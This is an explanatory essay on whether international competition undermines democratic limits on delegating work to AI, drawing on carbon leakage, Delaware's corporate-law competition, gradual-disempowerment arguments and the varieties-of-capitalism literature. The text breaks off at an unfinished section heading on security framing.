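# International competition as a limit on democratic restraint of AI

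## How restraint in one country can be evaded or abandoned

Delegation to AI means giving AI systems work or decisions that would otherwise fall to people, such as marking essays, screening job applicants or choosing which driver to discipline. Democratic restraint, or a brake, is a limit on that delegation that comes from voters, legislatures, courts, unions or organised protest. Such a limit applies only within one jurisdiction, such as a state, a province, a city or the EU. The firms that build AI, the computers that run it and the customers who pay for it can all be in different jurisdictions, and a government that holds back may see others go ahead. People disagree widely about how much restraint can survive under these conditions.

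The best-known law of this kind is the EU's AI Act. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala describes it as one of the most comprehensive frameworks so far. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, the Act requires systems that a person can oversee and override.

In September 2026 New York City imposed a moratorium of one school year on pupils' use of generative AI in its public schools, from the classes for two-year-olds up to 8th grade. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), put the number of pupils affected at nearly 600,000, two-thirds of the system. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, and pupils with disabilities keep their assistive tools. In June, 29 members of the City Council had asked for an immediate pause, as Fordham (2026) reported in *NYC council members urge pause on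 AI rollout in schools*. More than 250 education experts had already called for a five-year halt, according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026).

Unions can get limits on AI into a collective agreement without any new law. In May 2026, school bus drivers at Stock Transportation in Toronto ratified a three-year contract with protections against AI-driven surveillance. Their union, Unifor (2026), says that under the contract an algorithm cannot discipline a driver. An Australian agreement between the publisher Private Media and the journalists' union requires human oversight of AI in editorial work and limits the replacement of staff (Clifford, *Landmark agreement restricts AI use*).

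### Four routes

The simplest way for restraint to fail is for firms or computing to move abroad. A developer that faces costly safety tests in one country can move its engineers, or the data centre where it trains its models, to a country that doesn't require such tests. Marwala describes this kind of relocation but names no firm that has done it, so his article supports the claim that it can happen but doesn't show how much of it does.

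Sometimes a provider can avoid moving anything by running the model on foreign servers and selling the output over the internet to customers inside the stricter jurisdiction. For instance, a bus company under a strict local law might send its camera footage to an overseas contractor whose software scores the drivers. Both routes allow regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm places an activity where the rules are lightest while still serving the stricter market.

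Home firms may instead obey the rule, stay where they are and lose business. If a publisher must keep its sub-editors and a foreign competitor need not, the competitor can charge less and gradually take the market. Delegation to AI then grows abroad even though no company has relocated. Climate policy makes the same distinction. ACT Wiki's *Carbon leakage*, a reference entry for corporate treasurers, lists EU businesses moving production abroad separately from imports replacing EU products.

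The fourth route is competitive repeal, in which a government weakens, delays or never passes a rule for fear of losing ground to rivals. The other three routes are movements of activity, which somebody could in principle count, whereas competitive repeal is a political decision. It can happen even if no activity moves, because a legislature only has to believe that firms would leave. Jurisdictional defection is closely related. Here a jurisdiction refuses or abandons restraint to gain from the restraint of others, for example by courting firms that are unhappy with its neighbours' rules. Both may produce the same statute, but good evidence that firms rarely leave might reassure a government that fears losing them and would do less to stop one that sees an opportunity in its neighbours' restraint.

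American environmental policy is a fairly clear example of the fourth route operating on its own. Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, surveyed state regulators and compared their answers with studies of where firms locate. Many states relaxed their standards to attract or keep industry, but the standards had so little effect on firms' choices that the states were unlikely to get much in return. Brookings' *Environmental Protection & the States* reports no strong association between the cost of complying with environmental rules and business location. A later survey study, *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, found that state regulators are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. This is consistent with Engel's findings, although regulators can worry about industry without relaxing standards for it.

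### The leakage rate

Economists who study climate policy have a simple measure for activity that escapes a rule. The UN's climate science panel, in IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for AI:

leakage rate = rise in the activity elsewhere caused by the restraint ÷ fall in the activity at home

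Suppose a rule cuts delegation at home by 100 units, where a unit might be a thousand hiring decisions a year, but causes delegation abroad to rise by 30. The leakage rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3, and the net worldwide cut is 70 units. In general, the net cut is the cut at home multiplied by one minus the leakage rate.

At a rate of 1, the rule only moves delegation from one place to another. Above 1, it increases total delegation. If delegation falls by 100 units at home and rises by 130 abroad, for example, the world total rises by 30. This could happen if work moved from firms that use AI sparingly to rivals that use it for nearly everything. The rate can also drop below zero if other countries copy the rule, or if firms find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere (the "Brussels effect").

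The measure is harder to apply to AI than to carbon. Carbon dioxide can be measured in tonnes in any country, but there is no agreed unit of delegation. The numerator should also include only the growth in AI use caused by the restraint, which is hard to isolate because AI use is growing nearly everywhere, with or without a moratorium.

Leakage can also work through prices. The IPCC explains that when some countries burn less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Something similar might happen with AI if a restrained country bought less computing and the price fell for everyone else. This is an inference from fuel markets, and the effect would depend on how scarce computing was at the time.

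The bigger limitation is that the leakage rate cannot measure the fourth route, in which a parliament drops a bill out of fear. Delegation then does not fall at home and nothing rises abroad in response, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. The rules that survive to be studied are also probably not a random sample, because governments are more likely to keep those that do them little harm. The average leakage rate among existing rules could therefore be low even if many other rules never came into force.

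### Two aims of restraint

The success of a country's carbon limits depends almost entirely on leakage, the shift of emissions to other countries, because a tonne of carbon causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. With AI, the importance of leakage depends on whether restraint is meant to keep people in charge of one country's schools, courts and workplaces or to limit delegation to AI worldwide. The worldwide aim matters most to those who fear gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose influence over their societies step by step as AI takes over the work that now makes them necessary.

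High leakage defeats a policy's aim of limiting delegation worldwide, but not necessarily its aim at home. If the New York moratorium had a leakage rate of 0.9, then for every ten pupils the suppliers of classroom AI lost in the city, they would gain nine elsewhere who would not otherwise have used it. The policy would do almost nothing to limit delegation worldwide, but children in New York would still learn from teachers, as the city wanted.

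Moving a restricted AI activity abroad can weaken a country's restraint at home. Foreign suppliers may keep making the same decisions remotely, so a driver in Toronto who is scored by a system on a server overseas is still not being judged by a human. Lost market share has a slower effect. If a country's firms shrink year after year, it collects less tax, which makes it harder to pay human teachers, judges and caseworkers. The size of that loss would depend on which use of AI is restricted, and it looks small for a city's primary schools.

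### Delaware and the race to the bottom

In regulatory competition, lawmakers try to attract or keep businesses by offering more appealing rules than other jurisdictions. In a "race to the bottom", jurisdictions undercut one another until all of them have weaker rules than they would have chosen without competition. Scholars have debated the idea for half a century, mostly in relation to Delaware's company law.

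A company in the United States can incorporate in any state, wherever it has its headquarters, and that state's law then governs its internal affairs, such as what managers owe to shareholders (Kahan, 2023, *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*). The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* states that more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, a very small state. It also reports revenue of about $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Spotlight Delaware (2026) puts the incorporation business's contribution at about a third of the state's revenue.

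In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that this dependence had corrupted the law. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) sets out his reasoning. Managers decide where a company incorporates, and Delaware needs the incorporation fees, so its legislature and courts favour managers over shareholders. If another state offered managers better terms, Delaware would match them. Cary wanted the federal government to set minimum protections for shareholders nationwide.

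Ralph Winter, also a law professor and later a federal judge, replied in 1977 that the race is to the top. Investors pay less for shares in a company whose governing law treats them badly. The company therefore pays more for capital, earns less and its share price falls, until somebody buys it cheaply and reincorporates it under better law. Managers who want to keep their jobs should anticipate this and choose a law that investors like.

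Loewenstein doubts the premise that Cary and Winter share. He argues that other states have not tried very hard to compete, and that few of them have built the specialist business courts that make Delaware attractive. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that the real pressure comes from the federal government, because it can take over any issue that grows big enough. Kahan finds that neither theory holds in its extreme form, and that the moderate versions are so similar that evidence can hardly separate them. So we cannot tell from Delaware, the textbook example of a race, which way the race goes, or even whether there is much of one.

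Delaware's recent history is more useful for understanding competitive repeal. Its judges had cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla and ruled more strictly on conflicts of interest in other cases. Musk reincorporated his companies elsewhere, and Meta disclosed that it might do the same. According to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026), the governor then fast-tracked a bill, which passed easily in March 2025. It overturned several major court decisions and gave legal protection to some deals in which insiders are on both sides. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. Companies have continued to leave, but only in small numbers. Supporters credit the law with preventing a mass departure, while opponents say the threat was always exaggerated.

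The state's figures slightly favor the opponents. The Delaware Division of Corporations reports that the number of corporations registered in the state rose by about 6,000 in 2024, before the bill existed, and by about 24,000 in 2025. But those totals count small and large firms alike, and revenue from business taxes has been roughly flat since 2023. No one can observe what Meta would have done without the new law. Either way, the legislature rewrote the rules after a few departures, while the total number of corporations was still growing.

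*Corporate Charter Competition*, a 2017 essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that neither Delaware's citizens nor anyone else's elected representatives can meaningfully regulate corporations without first ending the competition for corporate charters, which can produce only deregulation. That seems too strong for the United States, where Congress has the power Roe describes. The argument is harder to dismiss when the competition is between countries, because they have no shared legislature with that power.

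Company law is also unusually easy to escape. A firm can reincorporate in another state with a vote and some paperwork, without moving its offices, staff or customers. Many limits on AI instead apply where people use it. A supplier of classroom software cannot avoid New York's moratorium by reincorporating in Nevada or moving its servers to Singapore, because the pupils are still in New York. Rules on building or training a model are closer to the Delaware case, because developers can do that work almost anywhere with enough power and chips.

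There are four competing views of what this means for AI. The most pessimistic is that restraint in one country only moves delegation elsewhere and leaves the total about the same. A second is that countries have long kept distinctive institutions under open competition and can do the same with AI. A third is that the danger comes from security politics, because once governments treat AI as a matter of national survival, officials take the decisions away from voters, whether or not rivalry requires it. The fourth is that restraint can work, but only if rival states agree to it together.

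## The case that restraint only moves delegation elsewhere

The most pessimistic of the four views starts from a claim about history. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have mostly served their citizens because they needed them. People paid the taxes, staffed the offices and fought the wars, so a ruler who neglected them ended up poorer and weaker. Governments funded mainly by oil already depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might become less responsive for the same reason.

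Competition between states makes it hard for any one country to avoid delegating power to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give more power to AI. They think the gains from moving first are especially large in military uses, economic planning and diplomacy, which gives states a reason to adopt AI early and aggressively.

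Kulveit and colleagues propose measures to slow delegation to AI, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human work in important sectors. But they expect these to be mostly "stopgaps". Each measure means giving up some value, and the more value is lost, the more a company gains by getting around it. If only some countries adopt the measures, the result could be a world in which "the most powerful economies are in states where the population is most disempowered". Kulveit and colleagues conclude that success depends on international coordination, which puts them close to the fourth view. A reader who accepts their reasoning but doubts that rival states will ever agree is left with the first view.

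A slightly different worry from leakage is that countries that restrain AI may grow more slowly than those that don't. Suppose each group produces half the world's output. If neither changes its policy and no firm moves, the leakage rate is zero. But if the countries without restraints grow faster, their share of the world economy rises every year, and the restraints cover less and less of it.

### How competition selects among states

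The reasoning behind this view comes largely from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who wrote on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject that idea. When they study how the bicycle or the aeroplane developed, they find people with competing visions and many dead ends. In their view, technology only creates options, and people decide whether to use them.

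In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe accepted the door but said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". (Dafoe was by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which builds the technology in question.) The argument is one of selection, much as in biology, and it runs in four steps:

1. States vary. Some delegate a great deal to AI and others hold back.
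2. They compete for security and markets, and no authority above them guarantees their safety.
3. If delegation brings wealth or military strength, the states that delegate gain on the rest.
4. The rest either copy them or lose resources to them.

The second step doesn't require anyone to be aggressive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states try to preserve their relative power because they can't count on help from others, and that automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. A government might therefore feel threatened by a neighbour's automation even if its own people are getting richer.

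The conclusion is about states as a group, so it leaves each of them a lot of freedom. Any parliament can refuse to delegate this year, and probably next year too. But if the argument is right, the most powerful states will still be those that delegated. Kulveit and colleagues similarly summarise Dafoe's 2015 paper on determinism as saying that everyone may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but economic and military competition constrains the outcome at large scale.

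That outcome can come about even if nobody wants it. In the interview, Dafoe gives the example of the agricultural revolution, which seems to have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. The usual explanation for why farming spread anyway is that a given area of land feeds far more farmers than hunters, so farmers came to outnumber the people who preferred the old life.

With Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel, Dafoe later applied this reasoning to the internal structure of states in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). "Anarchy" is the international relations term for the lack of a world government. They argue that a technology that looks beneficial can reduce well-being by making unequal kinds of state more competitive. Under competition, they write in a line that Kulveit and colleagues quote, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or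 not it is good for people".

Something similar could happen among companies. In a 2023 paper that Kulveit and colleagues also quote, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe how companies might gradually hand over control. Companies first automate their own operations to work faster. They then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies, because waiting for a human signature slows everything down. Eventually the automated firms supply one another in a closed loop, which Critch and Russell call a production web. They no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

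The second stage is the difficult one for a country that restrains AI. A firm that must keep a person in charge of each contract might charge a competitive price and still lose its foreign customers because it takes a day to answer. Lower wages or a subsidy wouldn't fix the delay. Critch and Russell's scenario is a thought experiment, however, and doesn't show how many industries would value speed that highly.

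### The size of the growth gap

How much pressure selection puts on a country depends on how far it falls behind by holding back. If two economies start at the same size, the ratio between them after *n* years is

ratio = ((1 + growth rate of the faster economy) ÷ (1 + growth rate of the slower economy))ⁿ

If one economy grows 3% a year and another grows 1.5%, the faster one gains about 34% on the slower one in 20 years. At 12% and 2%, it gains about 155% in ten years. These rates are examples rather than forecasts. The first difference in growth rates is ordinary between rich countries, and the second might appear if AI could do most work in one country while another refused to let it.

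| | 3% against 1.5% | 12% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the faster economy to double in size relative to the slower | 47 years | 7.4 years |
| Time for a faster economy that starts at a third of the size to catch up | 75 years | 12 years |
| Share of output the slower country must spend on defence to match a rival that spends 2% | 2.7% after 20 years | 5.1% after 10 years |

The defence figures assume that the two countries start equal and that a given sum buys each the same military strength. Even so, they show why the two cases differ so much politically. In the first, a government that restrains AI has decades to notice that it is falling behind, and can compensate with a modest rise in defence spending. In the second, its rival doubles in relative size within two American presidential terms.

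No large economy at the technological frontier has sustained growth close to 12% a year. China's economy grew at about 10% a year for three decades from 1980, but it was catching up by adopting methods that richer countries already used. AI could make faster growth possible because a skilled worker takes decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. If such systems could replace people in nearly all work, the effective labour force would grow as fast as the supply of chips and electricity allowed. But any important tasks that still needed people would limit overall growth.

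A limit on AI costs a country only the growth that the limit prevents, which is usually far less than everything AI might add to the economy. A rule that stops an algorithm from disciplining bus drivers, for example, would probably have no visible effect on the national accounts. The numbers in the right-hand column apply to a country that refuses AI across most of its economy, or in the few activities that drive growth everywhere else, such as research. Kulveit and colleagues mostly write about AI adoption as a whole, so their argument is much stronger against general refusal than against any single limit.

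### How often states lose

Selection in biology works because the losers die, but states now hardly ever do. Since 1945 conquest has very rarely eliminated a recognised country, and when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition reversed it within seven months. North Korea is many times poorer per person than South Korea, yet it has outlasted decades of predictions of its collapse. Its survival suggests that a state with nuclear weapons can lose an economic race badly without being absorbed by the winner, though its poverty is still a reason to avoid falling behind.

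Even when selection eliminated whole forms of government, it did so very slowly. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other forms of political organisation in Europe. They standardised weights and measures, for example, and had more rational economies along with a greater capacity to wage war. Yet the Hanseatic League, a federation of trading towns with no single ruler or territory, still held an assembly in 1669, long after its peak. Farming also spread slowly, taking around three thousand years to cross Europe. A democracy that could keep its preferred institutions for even a tenth of that time, about 300 years, could reasonably be satisfied.

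Copying is faster than elimination, and there is better evidence for it. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of technology adoption over the past two hundred years, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states and competition is therefore stronger. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, and governments' efforts to promote technology were related to their concerns about rising competition. Governments therefore seem to respond to rivals well before anyone conquers them, which supports the milder form of the selection argument's last step.

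The study supports the pessimistic view only up to a point, because adopting a technology is different from adopting a rival's way of using it. Countries with very different constitutions all built railways. For the pessimistic view to hold, a country would also have to copy how much its rival delegates, removing humans from decisions where their presence is a disadvantage, and the study doesn't test whether this happens. It also found slower adoption in a more concentrated international system, which unexpectedly suggests that AI adoption could be slower if a few countries dominate advanced AI.

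Rich countries can also decline relative to others for a long time without much harm to their democracy. Britain lost its industrial lead to the United States and Germany before the First World War. In the following decades, as it continued to lose ground, it gave the vote to all adult men and women, and in 1948 it founded the National Health Service.

Kulveit and colleagues have a good answer to this example. Britain needed its people throughout, as soldiers, munitions workers and taxpayers, and their paper cites research by the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly that links such needs to more inclusive government. Earlier competition often rewarded states that educated and enfranchised their populations, because an educated and loyal population was useful. If AI can fight, work and administer more cheaply, the same competition would stop rewarding those states. The record of the last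 two centuries may therefore depend on states needing their citizens, and it can't by itself show that democracies will cope with a rival that no longer does.

That reply and the large growth gap both depend on AI being able to replace people almost completely. If AI replaces people only partially, states still need many of their citizens and the gap stays modest. The pessimistic view therefore describes a world with very capable, widely used AI much better than it describes the years before that. Laws that parliaments pass in those earlier years could still matter, because they might affect who holds power when the pressure rises.

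### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026) offers a different, sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, are technologically deterministic. In Jedlička's reading, these scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which each loss of human influence makes the next more likely. They leave out negative feedback, such as strikes, protest movements or a sudden change in what the public thinks AI is for, so society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička finds this implausible given how people have reacted to past technologies, and expects AI futures to branch or reverse, with different political regimes adopting AI at different speeds.

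The charge is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the state, the economy and culture might keep one another in check, and they give reasons for doubting it. Companies can use economic power to lobby against regulation. A state that pays benefits to displaced workers gains leverage over them. An AI-equipped police force could make protest less effective. But Jedlička is right that there is a gap, because the paper explains why resistance might fail and has much less on how people would organise or when they would win.

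The best reply on behalf of the pessimists is Dafoe's remark about the door. Jedlička uses the same metaphor, borrowed from the military historian Alex Roland, to argue that people choose whether to go through. The selection argument is compatible with that choice, and even with a mass movement stopping delegation completely in one country, because it concerns what happens to that country afterwards, when its rivals continue to delegate. Jedlička offers different speeds of adoption in different regimes as a complication, but selection works on exactly that variation.

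But the reply fails if opposition arises in the leading countries at about the same time. Selection requires at least one state that both delegates heavily and is strong enough to put pressure on the others. If voters in the United States and officials in China each slowed delegation for domestic reasons, smaller countries would face much less pressure to speed up, even without a treaty. Resistance confined to a few medium-sized democracies would probably change little outside them.

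Beliefs about competition can also create the pressure they describe. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, competitive repeal in one country can convince its rivals that restraint is hopeless, even if the fear behind it was mistaken. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe considers a version of this complaint, that talk of inevitable AI stops citizens from imagining alternatives. He answers that a naive picture of what is possible hurts people who want to shape history, and that they should put their effort where the system won't counteract it. That advice is sensible when the pressure is known to be strong. With AI, the strength of the pressure depends on a growth gap that nobody has yet measured, and a government that assumes the 12% case when the 3%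 case is true would give up its limits for very little benefit.

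## The case that countries can keep their own institutions under competition

Political scientists argued over a similar question long before AI. In the 1990s, many people expected free trade and mobile capital to start a race to the bottom that would push all rich countries towards one economic model with weak unions, light regulation and low taxes. The main theoretical case against this prediction is the "varieties of capitalism" approach, which Hall and Soskice set out in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001).

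Hall and Soskice start with the firm, which has to solve coordination problems in five areas to do well: bargaining over pay and conditions, training, raising finance, dealing with other firms, and getting its own employees to cooperate. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States or Britain, firms solve these problems mostly through competitive markets and formal contracts. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany, Sweden or Japan, they rely more on long-term relationships, which unions, employers' associations and shareholdings between companies help to sustain. Hall and Soskice put six rich countries in the liberal group and ten in the coordinated one, and leave another six, including France and Italy, in between.

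Neither type was clearly more successful. The liberal economies grew faster between 1985 and 1998, at 3.2% a year against 2.3% for the other type, but most of that difference comes from Ireland, which grew at 6.5%. Without Ireland, the liberal average is about 2.5%.

### How German institutions support one another

Suppose an engineering firm spends three years training an apprentice machinist. A competitor that trains nobody could hire her by offering slightly higher pay, so every firm has a reason to leave the training to others. In Germany, unions and employers' associations set wages for a whole industry, which makes it hard for the competitor to outbid the firm that trained her. The associations also press large firms to take apprentices, and they agree with the unions on what each qualification should cover.

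The machinist takes a risk too, because some of what she learns is useful only in that firm. She is more likely to take it if she expects to keep her job. German employees can elect a works council, which has considerable authority over layoffs and working conditions, so managers can't easily dismiss her on a whim. But a firm can keep its skilled staff through a bad year only if its investors will accept low profits. German firms could traditionally count on this, because the banks and companies that financed them knew them well enough to judge them by more than their latest accounts.

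Each of these arrangements would work less well without the others. Hall and Soskice call two institutions complementary if the presence of one raises the returns from the other. American institutions also complement each other. Investors want profits now, managers can lay people off to deliver them, and workers, expecting to change jobs often, learn general skills that any employer will pay for.

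The two systems can lead firms to react differently to the same shock. When a rising currency made their exports more expensive abroad, British firms tended to pass the increase on to customers to protect their profits, while German firms held their prices and accepted lower returns to keep their market share.

### Why trade might deepen the differences

Countries export what they are comparatively good at producing, and Hall and Soskice argue that institutions help determine what that is. They call this comparative institutional advantage. German institutions suit steadily improving complicated products such as machine tools, because skilled workers can suggest changes without fearing for their jobs. American institutions suit fields such as biotechnology, where a firm may need to hire a whole team quickly and dismiss it if the project fails. Trade lets each country specialise in what its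 institutions support, so it can make countries more different from one another.

Firms can also split their activities between countries. Hall and Soskice call this "institutional arbitrage", citing Nissan, which put design facilities in California, and General Motors, which located an engine plant in Düsseldorf rather than in Spain. This differs from regulatory arbitrage, because General Motors was choosing a country with strong unions and works councils.

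If this is right, competitive repeal should be less common in coordinated economies. Employers who depend on industry-wide training and loyal staff could lose from deregulation, so some will side with unions against it. Employers in liberal economies have more to gain from it, and Hall and Soskice expect them to ask for it when competition increases.

A comparative advantage doesn't guarantee prosperity, though. Suppose a German team can make two software products or four machine tools in a year, while an American team can make six of either. The American team is better at both, but it gives up one software product for each machine tool it makes, while the German team gives up only half of one. Germany can therefore still export machine tools, but its wages will be between a third and two-thirds of the American level. Similarly, a country that restrained AI and became less productive at everything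 could go on trading and keep its institutions, but it would be poorer than its rival.

### The evidence on growth and welfare states

Hall and Gingerich (2009), in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, tested the idea of complementarity on 20 rich countries. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on labour relations and again on corporate governance, meaning how investors finance and control firms. A score of 0 means that markets do the coordinating, and 1 means that organisations and long-term relationships do. The United States scores 0 on both scales and Germany more than 0.9 on both. Hall and Gingerich then estimated how the scores were related to yearly growth in income per person from 1971 to 1997. With other factors, such as starting income and inflation, at their averages, one of their models comes to

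growth (%) = 2.99 − 1.78L − 2.38C + 4.00LC

where L is the score for labour relations and C the score for corporate governance. The last term captures complementarity, because it is large only when both scores are high. The model gives these growth rates for the four extreme cases:

| | Market-based corporate governance | Coordinated corporate governance |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based labour relations | 2.99% | 0.61% |
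| Coordinated labour relations | 1.21% | 2.83% |

A country does well with either system but badly with a mix of the two. Annual growth under the two consistent systems differs by only 0.16 percentage points, which would leave the coordinated country about 3% behind after 20 years.

The figures for the mixed systems are much less secure, because no real country is close to either extreme. Among countries that score below 0.3 on labour relations, the highest score on corporate governance is Australia's 0.47, so the 0.61% is an extrapolation. Hall and Gingerich describe their findings as robust, but the complementarity effect loses statistical significance in one of their four models if they leave out either Denmark or Italy. They also use a single set of scores, mostly from the early 1990s, for all 27 years.

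Research on welfare states gives the school some support. Geoffrey Garrett, in *Partisan Politics in the Global Economy* (1998), found that countries with strong left-wing parties and broad union movements kept public spending high as trade and capital mobility increased, without clearly worse growth. Duane Swank's *Global Capital, Political Institutions, and Policy Change in Developed Welfare States* (2002) found that the effect of mobile capital depended on domestic politics. Welfare states largely held up where unions and employers bargained nationally and parties shared power, and came under more pressure in market-oriented countries such as Britain. The countries that resisted best therefore relied on institutions built long before, so the evidence is less encouraging for countries that have yet to build them.

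Hall and Gingerich also compared the 1980s with the 1990s and early 2000s. The share of workers with a collective agreement fell from 58% to 48% in the liberal economies, but only from 76% to 75% in the coordinated ones. Social spending rose as a share of GDP in both groups. Employment protection in the coordinated economies weakened by about a quarter on the paper's index, but it was still nearly three times as strict as in the liberal group.

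The evidence for the theory's claims about innovation is weaker. Hall and Soskice compared German and American patents in 30 fields of technology and found that the two countries had nearly opposite specialisms. The United States did more in fields where breakthroughs matter, such as semiconductors, and Germany in fields of gradual improvement, such as engines. But they compared only two countries. Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, tested the predictions across the industrialised democracies and found that they failed. The supporting evidence depended heavily on the United States, which is an outlier even among liberal economies. America's lead in AI is likewise weak evidence that other countries would gain by adopting its labour laws, since New Zealand also has a liberal market economy and does not lead in AI.

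### What the critics think has changed

Wolfgang Streeck, a German sociologist, disputes the school's account of Germany, its favourite example. In *Re-Forming Capitalism* (2009) he followed German collective bargaining, social policy, public finance and corporate governance over several decades, and found that all four had gradually moved from central coordination towards competition. The share of German employees covered by a collective agreement has fallen from about three-quarters in the mid-1990s to about half today. Hall and Gingerich's averages for the coordinated economies stop too early to include much of that fall.

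Baccaro and Howell (2011), in *A Common Neoliberal Trajectory*, make a broader version of the case using data on 15 countries from 1974 to 2005. On average, the share of workers in unions fell by 0.39 percentage points a year, or about 12 points over the period. Hall and Soskice had reported rising membership in the coordinated economies, but their figures ended in 1992, and the decline in Sweden, Denmark and Finland began in the 1990s. Strikes also became rarer almost everywhere. But Baccaro and Howell found no general decline in a measure that combines centralised bargaining with national deals between governments, unions and employers, and countries continued to differ on it.

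Critics don't regard the survival of a country's institutions as strong evidence for this case, because an institution can keep its form while its function changes. Centralised wage bargaining once made pay more equal, but unions and employers can also use it to hold wage growth below productivity growth, which might not happen in an unregulated market. A works council can likewise turn from a check on management into a body that helps management get its plans accepted. In France, a 2004 law allowed firm-level agreements to depart from industry-wide ones in most cases. Each of these changes gives employers more freedom to run the workplace as they like. In *Unhinged* (2017), Baccaro and Howell argue that employers in Sweden and Germany gained this freedom mostly without outright deregulation.

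Kathleen Thelen takes a position between the two camps in *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity* (2014). She accepts that rich countries have all moved towards markets, but thinks they have done so in different ways, and that the differences matter a great deal to workers. The United States weakened collective protection for workers generally. Germany kept it for its core manufacturing workers, while a growing number of service workers lacked it. Danish firms can dismiss staff fairly easily, but the state pays for generous benefits and retraining.

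Some of this dispute is about what counts as persistence. For Hall and Gingerich, institutions persist if the gap between the two groups stays wide. Baccaro and Howell ask whether the institutions still stop employers from doing what they would otherwise do, and Thelen would look at who bears the risk when a job disappears. If union coverage falls from 80% to 60% in one country and from 40% to 20% in another, both have moved in the same direction but the gap is unchanged, so both camps could claim to be right. Baccaro and Howell's test is the most useful for democratic restraint of AI because it shows whether a limit still binds anyone.

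The evidence doesn't prove that foreign competition undid the old institutions. Streeck thinks that much of the German change came from within. According to Baccaro and Howell, France's main parties all wanted a more flexible labour market after unemployment rose and older economic policies seemed to have failed. Voters and politicians can abandon a restraint because they have stopped believing in it, and the trend in the data would look much the same as if competition had forced them to.

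### Who decides how AI is used

If the varieties-of-capitalism school is even partly right, countries could use the same AI systems to the same extent but keep different rules about who decides, and so might delegate different amounts of authority to AI. Strict employment protection might delay adoption somewhat, as some economists believe it did with computers in Europe, but the rules could still differ after the technology had spread. In Germany, an employer already needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and since 2021 a council that has to assess an AI system can call in an outside expert. A non-union employer in most of the United States can usually install the same software without asking anyone.

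The critics' distinction between form and function applies here too. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. Because the employer couldn't see what they did there, the works council's right over monitoring didn't apply. That is a reasonable reading of a law about surveillance, but it means AI can take over much of the work without the council having a say under that law. Most German private-sector employees don't have a works council.

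Some limits on AI could make business sense. A machinist who thinks her employer will replace her with an AI system has good reason to keep quiet about the tricks that make her machine run well. If the works council has secured a promise that the system won't be used to dismiss her, she may help improve it. This extends Hall and Soskice's argument about job security and gradual innovation to AI, and it would apply only where the system needs knowledge that workers have and managers don't.

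New York's schools, Toronto's bus drivers and an Australian publisher's journalists have obtained limits on AI, all in liberal market economies. The theory expects employers in such economies to favour deregulation, so it gives little reason to think these limits will last. They will have to depend on voters and on the strength of particular unions.

Even in Germany, employers' support for the old institutions depends on their need for skilled and cooperative workers. If an AI system could do the machinist's job, the firm would no longer need to train apprentices, protect them from poaching or find investors patient enough to let it keep them on in a recession. Because the institutions are complementary, losing one would reduce the value of the rest. In Hall and Gingerich's model, growth falls from 2.83% to 0.61% when a fully coordinated country switches to market-based labour relations,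 and the country can recover only by restoring what it lost or by moving its corporate governance to markets as well. The exact numbers are doubtful, but the incentive to move corporate governance to markets too is plausible. *Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism* treats institutions as political compromises rather than inputs to production. On that view, works councils could survive after employers stopped finding them useful, but only if unions and voters were strong enough to insist on keeping them.

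## The case that security framing takes AI decisions away from voters

On the third view, how politicians and companies describe the rivalry helps limit restraint, because a government that drops an AI rule for fear of a rival is acting on somebody's description of that rival. When New Yorkers argue about classroom AI as a question of how children learn, parents and teachers can claim to know as much as anyone. If they argued about whether America will fall behind China, generals, intelligence officials and technology executives would become the experts, and a parent's opinion would count for much less.

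### How an issue becomes a matter of security

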